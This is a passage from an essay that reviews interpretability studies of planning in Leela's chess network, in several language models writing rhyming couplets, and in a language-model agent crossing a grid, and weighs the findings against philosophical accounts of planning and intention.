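Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for lookahead in positions where it ought to matter most. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They removed any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the winning side's moves more than a 10 per cent chance, because a puzzle that such a small network can solve probably doesn't need lookahead. They also removed those that the large network they were studying got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's moves separately.

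The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could use activation patching to test whether it depends on information at h4, where the rook has not yet arrived. For each puzzle they made a second board by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose the change that affected the tiny network least, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player who looked ahead. They then patched the large network's numbers for the altered board into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

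They measured the damage in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives the winning move. About two thirds of the way through the network, replacing the numbers at the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's square as well, replacing the numbers at the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

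Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the choice of the first move. Attention heads are components that carry information from one square to another, and one of them, L12H12, often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Switching off that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a rook, bishop or knight could move between. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, so that the network could register a piece arriving there but not what it would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines.

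Finally, they trained a probe to predict from the network's activity where the third move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on a network with random weights. They did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, they could not say whether the network compares lines.

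Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question and also tested longer lines. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and they located the seventh move poorly, though still better than chance. To study alternatives, Cruz picked 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Corrupting the information at the third move's square on one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if the network compares lines by what happens later in them. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved, and when the line ends in mate. Cruz conceded that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

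### Solutions that disappear

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at what happens inside the network when it plays the wrong move. They switched off everything that the layers after a given layer add, and fed the result into the final step that turns numbers into move probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would make if it ended at that layer.

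The network often ranked the winning move first in some middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles where this happens "forgotten". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, which is more than one forgotten puzzle for every three solved. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

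The winning side gives up material in 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions, and about three quarters of the winning first moves are checks. In 68 per cent of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to test whether lookahead breaks down in them. The third move's square and the connection in L12H12 mattered as before. A probe could locate the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The researchers had also kept only puzzles in which the network gave each later move of the winning side more than a 50 per cent chance once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish the winning line even though it did not choose the first move.

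It is harder to say how often lookahead is the reason a middle layer favours the winning move. Patching the third move's square had a clear effect in 86 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers could test. They then looked at the puzzles where it had this effect and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the connection in L12H12 knocked the move out of first place in 30 per cent of these, compared with 6 per cent when they cut the strongest other connection in the same head. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 per cent. These are minimum figures, since the information can travel by other paths. But in many puzzles, a middle layer could still have favoured the right move for a cruder reason, such as a general tendency to favour captures.

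### A mate in two

One of the forgotten puzzles shows both possibilities. Black has a queen on h3, a rook on d8 and a bishop on b7, and White's king is on g1. Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check. The king has to recapture, and the rook then mates on d1, with the bishop covering the escape square g2. Any other first move leaves Black worse off by more than four pawns, according to the engine Stockfish. The probabilities below, in per cent, come from the logit lens at four stages.

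| Black's move | After the first layer | Two layers before the end | One layer before the end | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

After the first layer, the network favours almost any capture the queen can make, so the 46 per cent it gives the winning capture there is not evidence of lookahead. Two layers before the end, the losing captures have become unlikely and the winning one has a probability of 88 per cent. The last two layers then favour a different move, and the network retreats its queen to c8. Lookahead still has a small effect on the output. When the researchers cut the connection that carries information from d1, where the rook would mate, to f1, the probability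 of the capture fell from 5.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent.

The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Here it gave Black a 1.4 per cent chance of winning and a 96 per cent chance of losing. When the researchers showed it the board after the capture on f1, it gave Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning. Across forgotten puzzles in general, the estimated chance of winning rose less sharply, from an average of 22 per cent before the winning move to 76 per cent after it.

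### A preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to play safe. To measure this they used an old version of Stockfish, which scores positions by hand-written terms such as the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, they calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change each term on average:

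Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) × Δ*c*(*m*),

where *π*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*(*m*) is the change that the move makes to the term. Early and middle layers leaned towards moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network by pushing its activity, one layer before the end, in the direction that reduces the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. They had worked out this direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. The network now solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

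The steering result is good evidence that caution causes many of the failures. It is weaker evidence that caution suppresses a finished calculation, because the same steering also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering seems to make the network more aggressive everywhere, and aggression helps in puzzles. The claim that the network had already worked out a line therefore depends on the evidence from patching and from severing connections.

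The network's caution can be useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version without the last layer was rated about 600 points below the full network, which means it could expect to score about three points in every hundred games against it. But in the forgotten puzzles, caution is a mistake even by the standard of the network's own training. When the researchers ran the search that produces its training targets, 93 per cent of the search went to the winning move. Such positions are probably so rare that training never corrected the habit.

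### Two forecasts of the same move

Suppose two people want to predict Black's move in the mate in two. One looks inside the network, finds the line to d1 and the 88 per cent, and concludes that the network plans to win by sacrificing its queen. The other takes Dennett's intentional stance and reasons that a player who wants to win and can force mate ought to do so. Both predict the capture, but the network plays another move.

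Here the evidence from inside the network supports the idealised ascription, but the move contradicts both. Dennett's chess program raised the opposite problem, since it regularly brought its queen out but contained no statement that it should. We would forecast Leela's move better by copying that program's critic and ascribing a weakness, such as worrying too much about threats. But we would do badly if we expected the network to refuse every sacrifice. In 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, all of which the network solves, the opponent's reply lands on the square that the first piece has just reached, often because it captures a sacrificed piece.

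The broader ascription, that the network finds winning moves, survives by the compression measure. It solves 88.6 per cent of the general puzzles. If a position has 35 legal moves, reporting one of them takes 5.1 bits. With "it plays the winning move" as the rule and 11.4 per cent of exceptions, the cost is about

*H*(0.114) + 0.114 × log₂ 34 ≈ 1.1 bits.

This is a real pattern, and the lookahead experiments help to explain it. But the particular claim that the network plans to capture on f1 in this position is wrong. A finding about machinery the network uses in many positions does not automatically establish what it plans in one of them.

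### Three verdicts on the sacrifice

We could say that the network has the plan but fails to act on it. This suits representationalists, because something inside the network carries information about the mating square and pushes the output towards the capture, and the same mechanism helps to settle the move in solved puzzles. But they then have to explain what makes the line a plan and not merely a possibility. Chess players picture many lines they don't intend to play, and Cruz found that L12H12 carries information about the best line even in puzzles where the network prefers another move. The 88 per cent doesn't show a decision either, because it describes a shortened network that the researchers constructed, and the full network never acts on it. Representationalists therefore need to explain what it is for the network to be committed to a line, as well as what it is to represent one,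 and it is hard to say what commitment would be in a system that computes its move in a single pass.

Instrumentalists will more naturally say that there is no such plan, since ascribing it predicts the wrong move. Defenders of psychologism can agree, because the whole forward pass produced the retreat to c8, and the lookahead was outweighed in it. Neither has to deny that the network plans in the puzzles it solves. Instrumentalists and those who hold the real-patterns reading must again decide whether edited play counts. The network plays a wrong move both in a forgotten puzzle and in one it never came close to solving, so for them the two differ only if it also matters that a small edit can often make the network play the forgotten sacrifice.

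One compromise is to say that only part of the network plans the sacrifice. This view has behavioural support, because we can let that part play on its own. Sandmann and colleagues set up each shortened network as a bot on Lichess. The one without the last layer would take on f1 in our position, so anyone who ascribed the plan to it would predict its move correctly.

It is hard to choose which part of the network to call the planner without already knowing the right move. We can stop the network after any layer and treat the result as a player, but these players disagree. In another puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice, and the player that stops two layers before the end prefers a rook move. The last two layers make the knight move the first choice again, and the full network solves the puzzle. Calling a part the planner only where it happens to be right explains nothing. The attention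 heads that carry information back from the squares of future moves do similar work in many positions, so we could pick them instead, but they don't choose moves. They may contribute to planning as memory does in people, and we don't usually say that someone's memory has a plan.

### The player who sees the win and plays safe

People also see winning lines and then play something else. Suppose a club player sees that she can take on f1 with her queen and then mate with her rook, but she moves the queen to c8 instead. She may have decided to sacrifice the queen and then lost her nerve, in which case she had a plan and failed to carry it out. Or she may have only considered the line and never trusted it, perhaps because she suspected that she had missed a defence. We could ask her which it was, or find out whether she thought she was winning when she touched the queen.

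The network's estimate of a 96 per cent chance of losing could mean that it never judged the line to be good. But the estimate reflects how the network itself is likely to play on, so a low one may mean only that the network will probably not play the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues averaged its estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the probability of each move. For forgotten puzzles, this gave a 23 per cent chance of winning, close to the network's direct estimate of 22 per cent. In the mate in two, however, the capture alone would add 5.8 percentage points to the average, yet the network gave Black only a 1.4 per cent chance of winning. In that position, at least, it seems not to detect the win until the queen has captured.

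Giving a doubtful player more time would also help show whether she was unsure of a line or had lost her nerve. If she checks the line again and plays it, she was unsure. Leela behaves like this when the researchers switch its search back on. With enough search, the engine plays the winning moves that the policy network drops, though it needs more search than it would if it took its first guesses from the second-to-last layer. But the extra search runs in a separate program that calls the network repeatedly, so the plan to sacrifice belongs to the whole engine. This doesn't show that the network had the plan by itself.

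For the network alone, "it considered the sacrifice" fits the evidence better than "it planned the sacrifice". Considering a line doesn't imply that the network will make the capture, and the line can affect the output without deciding it. If the network considered the sacrifice, we would also expect a push against caution to repair more of the forgotten puzzles than of those in which the winning move never came to the top. In the general set, the push repaired 62 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34 per cent of the others. Someone who saw only the network's moves could not have told the two groups apart.

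## Rhyming language models with and without a stored target word

Leela chooses a single move, so a line it considers can affect only that move. A language model writing a poem, however, may produce half a dozen tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) before it reaches the word that has to rhyme. If it has already chosen that word, the choice should affect the words leading up to it.

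Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning. If the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the second has to rhyme with it and make sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A model that improvises writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end, while a model that plans chooses "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads to it. A reader can't tell which method produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", because a model that improvises may also reach a point where "rabbit" fits.

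### The rabbit and the habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that line. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's inner computation with 30 million separate features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic, so researchers can label them and trace how they affect one another.

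Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token that marks the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the last one changed too. They also injected a feature for "green", which rhymes with nothing in the poem. Given a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally ended the second with "peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

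Two further results support the view that the model was planning. The researchers traced why it had written "like" mid-line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. They also repeated the suppression and injection at each token, and only the changes at the newline made any difference. This is close to the strongest evidence an intervention could provide, because changing the stored target also changed the preparation for it.

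However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The 70 per cent counts every line that ended in the injected word, even if the word didn't fit the rest of the line. One success followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green". Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

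### Where open models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in fourteen open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the study, and each model then wrote its own second lines. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word of the model's line from its activity at a single token, and tested them on the other 200.

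The last word came on average eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets, probes at the newline did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3 this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

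Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They used activation patching to copy the activity at one token from the "fear" version into the "fright" version, then let the model write the second line. If that activity determined the rhyme, the new line should rhyme with "fear". One patched line was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how many of 100 lines switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activity at every layer.

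| Model | Copying the last word of the first line | Copying the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

No other model in the study scored above 7 for the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the last word's activity in the early layers changes the rhyme, but this largely stops working around layer 30, where copying the newline's activity starts to work. Copying the newline's activity at layer 33 alone changed 63 per cent of lines. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only the information these heads had taken from the last word changed 57 per cent of lines.

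In Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, a probe can read the coming rhyme at the newline, but replacing everything at the newline hardly ever changes the rhyme. Like the network that counts black shapes, the model carries information in a place where it does not use it. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline simply attends to the word before it and so picks up that word's sound, whether or not anything later depends on it. The model gets the rhyme directly from "fright".

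Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found much the same pattern when they steered 23 open models. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", they averaged a model's activity over 85 first lines of each kind, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activity at one token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

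The two studies mostly agree about the facts but draw opposite conclusions. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters, while Ma and Rui conclude that one model out of fourteen forms an active planning site. They disagree largely about what steering at the last word shows. A model that improvises also has to look back at that word when it needs a rhyme, so changing its record of the word will change the rhyme even if it planned nothing. A line break has no sound, so a model that takes its rhyme from the newline must have stored the rhyme there.

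Size alone doesn't explain which models store a target word. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. Gemma2 9B responded to steering at the newline, but copying the newline had no effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026.

### Writing towards the rhyme

Planning a rhyme involves choosing words that lead to it as well as storing it early. Maar and colleagues give an example from Gemma2 9B. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original line from the third word on.

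To measure this across models, they took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and removed the last word and the whole first line, so the prompt no longer showed which rhyme was needed. They then asked the model to finish the line. If the line had been written to lead up to "trick", the model should still choose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. All 23 models did so. The models completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme.

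Some of this may come from the topic of the first line rather than from planning. A first line that ends in "pain" is probably about something sad, and a sad second line may well end in "rain" even if the model wasn't planning a rhyme. Maar and colleagues compared how often each rhyme sound appeared with how often the others did, which doesn't remove the effect of the topic. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" may also carry some of the meaning those words share.

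Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a stricter test to five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They say that a model plans only if an inner representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. Their first task required looking only a little way ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". All five models were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was "a". Only the largest did so when it was "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

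In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting features like these to zero made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, even in models that usually failed the task. The features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", which a model can get right by default. This is good evidence of lookahead, although only to the word right after the article.

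They found much less evidence of a stored target word in couplets. The largest model completed about 60 per cent of 985 couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80 per cent counting rhymes that share only a vowel. It showed little sign of a target when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that register the end of a line of verse directed its attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features such as "rhymes with -ayed" into the second line, and these led the model to a rhyming word.

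Hanna and Ameisen reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected strong ones from another couplet. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words before the rhyme changed too. To test whether those words suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the model's original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme and asked it to finish each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered line was no better preparation for that rhyme than the original. The researchers did find a few short-range cases of preparation, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

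Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and reported that the models' lines do lead up to the rhyme. Their result probably differs from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small difference in how well the two lines prepared for that word. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the second could indicate the rhyme. This makes their test sensitive to small advantages, but also to the topic. Both results would make sense if Qwen3's lines lean slightly towards their rhymes but the model doesn't build them around a chosen word.

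### Small models that seem to improvise

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They required a planning feature to promote a word that comes later in the text. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word altogether. No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. About 26,000 features contributed to the choice of "habit", including one group that responded to sounds such as "et" and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. The model seems to have chosen "habit" because it fit both the sound and the idea of compulsion.

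The same model does sometimes plan when it writes code. The researchers examined sixty short programming tasks the model had solved, and labelled thirteen as planning and eleven as improvisation. One of the thirteen was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. While the model was writing the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later tell the program which item to sort by. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed the tests.

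An attempt to replicate the Anthropic result on open models first seemed to succeed but ended up providing evidence of improvisation. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words in "-out" and injected one for "around", at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent when this was done at the last token before the gap, and did not change when it was done at any other token.

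As with Haiku, the change worked at only one token. For Haiku that token was the newline, several words before the rhyme, but here it was the token immediately before the rhyme. A change there acts directly on the next word, so it would work just as well on a model that improvises its rhymes. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin accepted that the newline has no effect on the rhyme in these models and limited the claim of replication to the finding that a single position mattered.

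In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then gave the newline intervention a better chance to show an effect by letting the models write the whole last line afterward. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was strong but lasted only one word. "Around" began 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

All of these attempts depended on picking the right features, so Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that did not use features. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's entire activity, at every layer, from one to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin copied nothing. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines, and a similar procedure had switched 67 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. Gemma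 2 2B therefore does not take its rhymes from the newline.

Jacopin considers three explanations: large models may plan while small ones do not, the plan may take a form that the features can't show, or these models may improvise. The copying test counts against a hidden plan at the newline, but not against one that forms later in the line. Jacopin therefore reports that the tests did not recover a plan, without claiming to have refuted one.

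### How a search can miss a plan

Several of these studies could easily have missed what they found. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-27B, nothing happened. Replacing the top two or three together had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. If they had stopped at three, they would have found no route from the last word to the newline.

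Where the intervention is made also matters. Jacopin tried six standard methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all of them failed. One was a steering vector similar to Maar and colleagues'. It could change the answer "Paris" to "Berlin" with 39 per cent probability, but it stayed below half a per cent for all twenty rhyme groups. Jacopin concluded that these methods can't detect planning, but the location is a more likely reason for the failure than the method. Jacopin added the rhyme vector near the gap, while Maar and colleagues changed rhymes in every model they tested by adding theirs at the last word of the first line.

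Methods that rely on features can find only what the features capture. Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features, but the researchers found planned words in only half of the poems. Jacopin's transcoders were much smaller, and the search selected features by the words they promote, so it favoured features that promote the next word. The effect of an injection can also depend heavily on which feature is injected. In one Qwen3 model, replacing one injected feature with another increased the effect on the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

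Nainani and colleagues used features only from the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer. This might have hidden the plan in Gemma-3-27B, where attention heads carry the rhyme to the newline and replacing the output of feed-forward blocks there had no effect. They also excluded cases where suppressing a feature turned the text into nonsense or where the later word was already in the prompt. They could not classify 36 of the 60 programming tasks as either planning or improvisation.

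Activation patching doesn't depend on features, but it can miss a plan that exists in more than one place. Maar and colleagues suspect that in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, some information about the rhyme passes directly from the last word of the first line to later words, bypassing the newline, and that this weakens steering there. A plan that the model rebuilds at every word would be even harder to detect by changing one token at a time. Probes can miss rhymes too, because the pronouncing dictionary used to score them doesn't list every valid rhyme.

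So a failed search should count against a plan only to the extent that the search would have found the plan if it existed. It is strong evidence against a rhyme stored at the newline of Gemma 2 2B, but very weak evidence against a plan spread over several words.

### A real version of Block's pair

Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B are something like the pair of systems in Block's argument, which behave alike but work differently inside. Both models usually rhyme, but only one takes its rhyme from the newline. However, neither model looks up its lines, and nobody has shown that the two would match in every poem.

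An instrumentalist will first ask what "it planned the rhyme" predicts. Most of its success comes from predicting that the line will rhyme, which holds for both models. Suppose a thousand words could end a line and twenty of them rhyme. Specifying the last word then takes about 10 bits. If we use the 85 and 75 per cent in the table as rough rhyming rates, expecting a rhyme reduces that by about 4.2 bits per couplet for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The difference comes only from how often each model rhymes, not from where it stores the sound. To add anything to this, the word "planned" would have to predict something about the middle of the line.

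Representationalists can say that the claim is true of Gemma-3-27B, because a state at the newline carries the rhyme and causes the last word to fit it. Ma and Rui showed that this state carries a sound, but not that it carries a particular word, so the plan is weaker than Haiku's. Llama is harder to judge because its rhyme depends on a state at "fright", the last word of the previous line. That state could be a plan to end the next line in "-ight" or just a memory of how the previous one ended. Hanna and Ameisen regard similar features in Qwen-3 as forward planning because they cause a later rhyme. But a poet who looks back at the first line when she needs a rhyme has not planned the rhyme, even though that line determines it.

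Defenders of psychologism think it matters how the line came about, so they can say that Haiku planned "rabbit" and Gemma-2-2B improvised "habit", even if the two had written identical poems. But they should be careful about Llama, because a model can have a plan without storing it in one place. Before every word, it could use "fright" to compute that "night" would make a good ending, and choose the next word accordingly. That would be inefficient, but it would still be planning. Ma and Rui's results rule out a rhyme stored at Llama's newline, but they don't rule out this kind of repeated planning.

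The commitment missing in Leela is also in doubt here. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Iwan Williams about whether states like Haiku's "rabbit" features are intentions. Williams thinks these states plausibly meet three conditions on intentions, since they work to bring about what they represent, can concern something several words away, and can have abstract content. But an intention should also settle a question and resist reopening it, and fit into a wider system of plans. Williams doubts that the features do this, because the word the model doesn't choose goes on influencing how it writes the line. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not intentions in our sense. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well keep a Plan B, and often carry out Plan A in a way that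 leaves the alternative open. On their view, a line that could end in either "rabbit" or "habit" might come from a careful planner, and we can't find out whether it does by studying the features in isolation.

They propose observing what models do in varied circumstances, which the real-patterns reading also requires. Changing the first line won't distinguish a model with a stored rhyme from one without. The model with the stored rhyme computes its activity at the newline from the words before it, so replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the stored rhyme too. Any difference has to show up in how well the second line leads up to its ending.

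One could test this by blocking the last word just as the model is about to write it. Suppose the model has written "His hunger was like a starving" and the program running it blocks "rabbit". If the model built the line for that word, it has no good alternative, because "habit" rhymes but makes no sense there. If it wrote the line without a target, other rhymes should fit about as well as "rabbit" did. We could then compare the result with what the model writes when told in advance not to use "rabbit". A model that plans should do much better with the warning, because it can write a different line, as Haiku did when the researchers suppressed the feature. A model that improvises should benefit less. The test needs no access to the model's inner workings, and would also detect a model that rebuilds its plan at every word.

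None of these studies ran that test, but Hanna and Ameisen came close when they steered Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme at the end of a line written for an old one. The model did as well as it did with a line written for the new rhyme, as we would expect of an improviser. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the two models that use the newline, also do better on the study's measures of planning, but they leave open whether the newline is the reason.

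The programming tasks are the best evidence that labels based on a model's inner workings can pick out differences in behaviour. Nainani and colleagues had labelled each task as planned or improvised using the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google trained to follow instructions. They then gave the same tasks to the base version, which lacks that training. The base version solved all eleven tasks labelled as improvised but only seven of the thirteen labelled as planned. If the six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have been planned tasks about one time in eighty. The planned tasks may just have been harder. Even so, the instruction-trained version solved all 24, so its successes alone could not have shown which tasks the base version would fail.

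## A language-model agent crossing a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a task with more room for planning than a couplet. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a small walled grid to reach a goal square. They judged from its moves whether it was pursuing the goal, judged again from its inner activity, and compared the results.

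The model received the grid as text, with a symbol for each square marking a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. At each step, it could reason in words before choosing to move up, down, left or right, and then it received the updated grid. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The prompt included no record of earlier moves, so the model had to work out its route from scratch each time.

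Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding distant squares until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, one of the strongest models at the time, doubled back needlessly. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether a bad move meant that the agent was pursuing a different goal or that the task was too hard for it.

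### Moves against the shortest path

The grids in the main experiment were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to full mazes with no loops. The agent made ten attempts at each of 300 random grids. The researchers used a search algorithm to find which moves lay on a shortest path, then measured the share of the agent's moves that were among them. That share was 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent in full mazes. It also fell as the grids grew, from 97.3 per cent on the smallest to 78.7 per cent on the largest.

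Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that pursues the goal should behave like this, but so should one that follows a crude rule such as "step towards the goal unless there is a wall in the way". Better evidence against a crude rule comes from grids where a locked door blocked the route and the agent had to fetch a key first. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts, whereas the rule would have left it standing at the door.

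The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which no longer had any use. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. On another set of grids, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, and the agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key.

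### A blurred map and a short plan

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, to test what information it contained about the grid. The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or empty. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent of squares on average, but a more powerful one was right for about 70 per cent. The better probe nearly always labelled the goal's true square correctly, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was poor at locating walls. The model seemed to have a rough map that was good enough to show approximately where it was and where it had to go. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

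They also trained a decoder to read the agent's next ten moves from the same activity. It output all ten at once, because a decoder that produced them one by one could have guessed later moves from earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it got an unbroken run of moves right.

| Moves right in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 25 |
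| 4 | 13 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model begins with a rough plan for several steps, and that reasoning sharpens the next move at the expense of later ones. This is plausible, but they compared their decoder with random guessing, which is easy to beat. In the Sokoban work, the baseline was a probe trained on the board itself. An observer who looked at the grid and assumed that the language-model agent would take a shortest path would have predicted two thirds of its moves in the full mazes, where there is only ever one best move. The decoder was also a small four-layer network, so it may have worked out part of the route from the blurred map instead of reading off a route the model had already planned.

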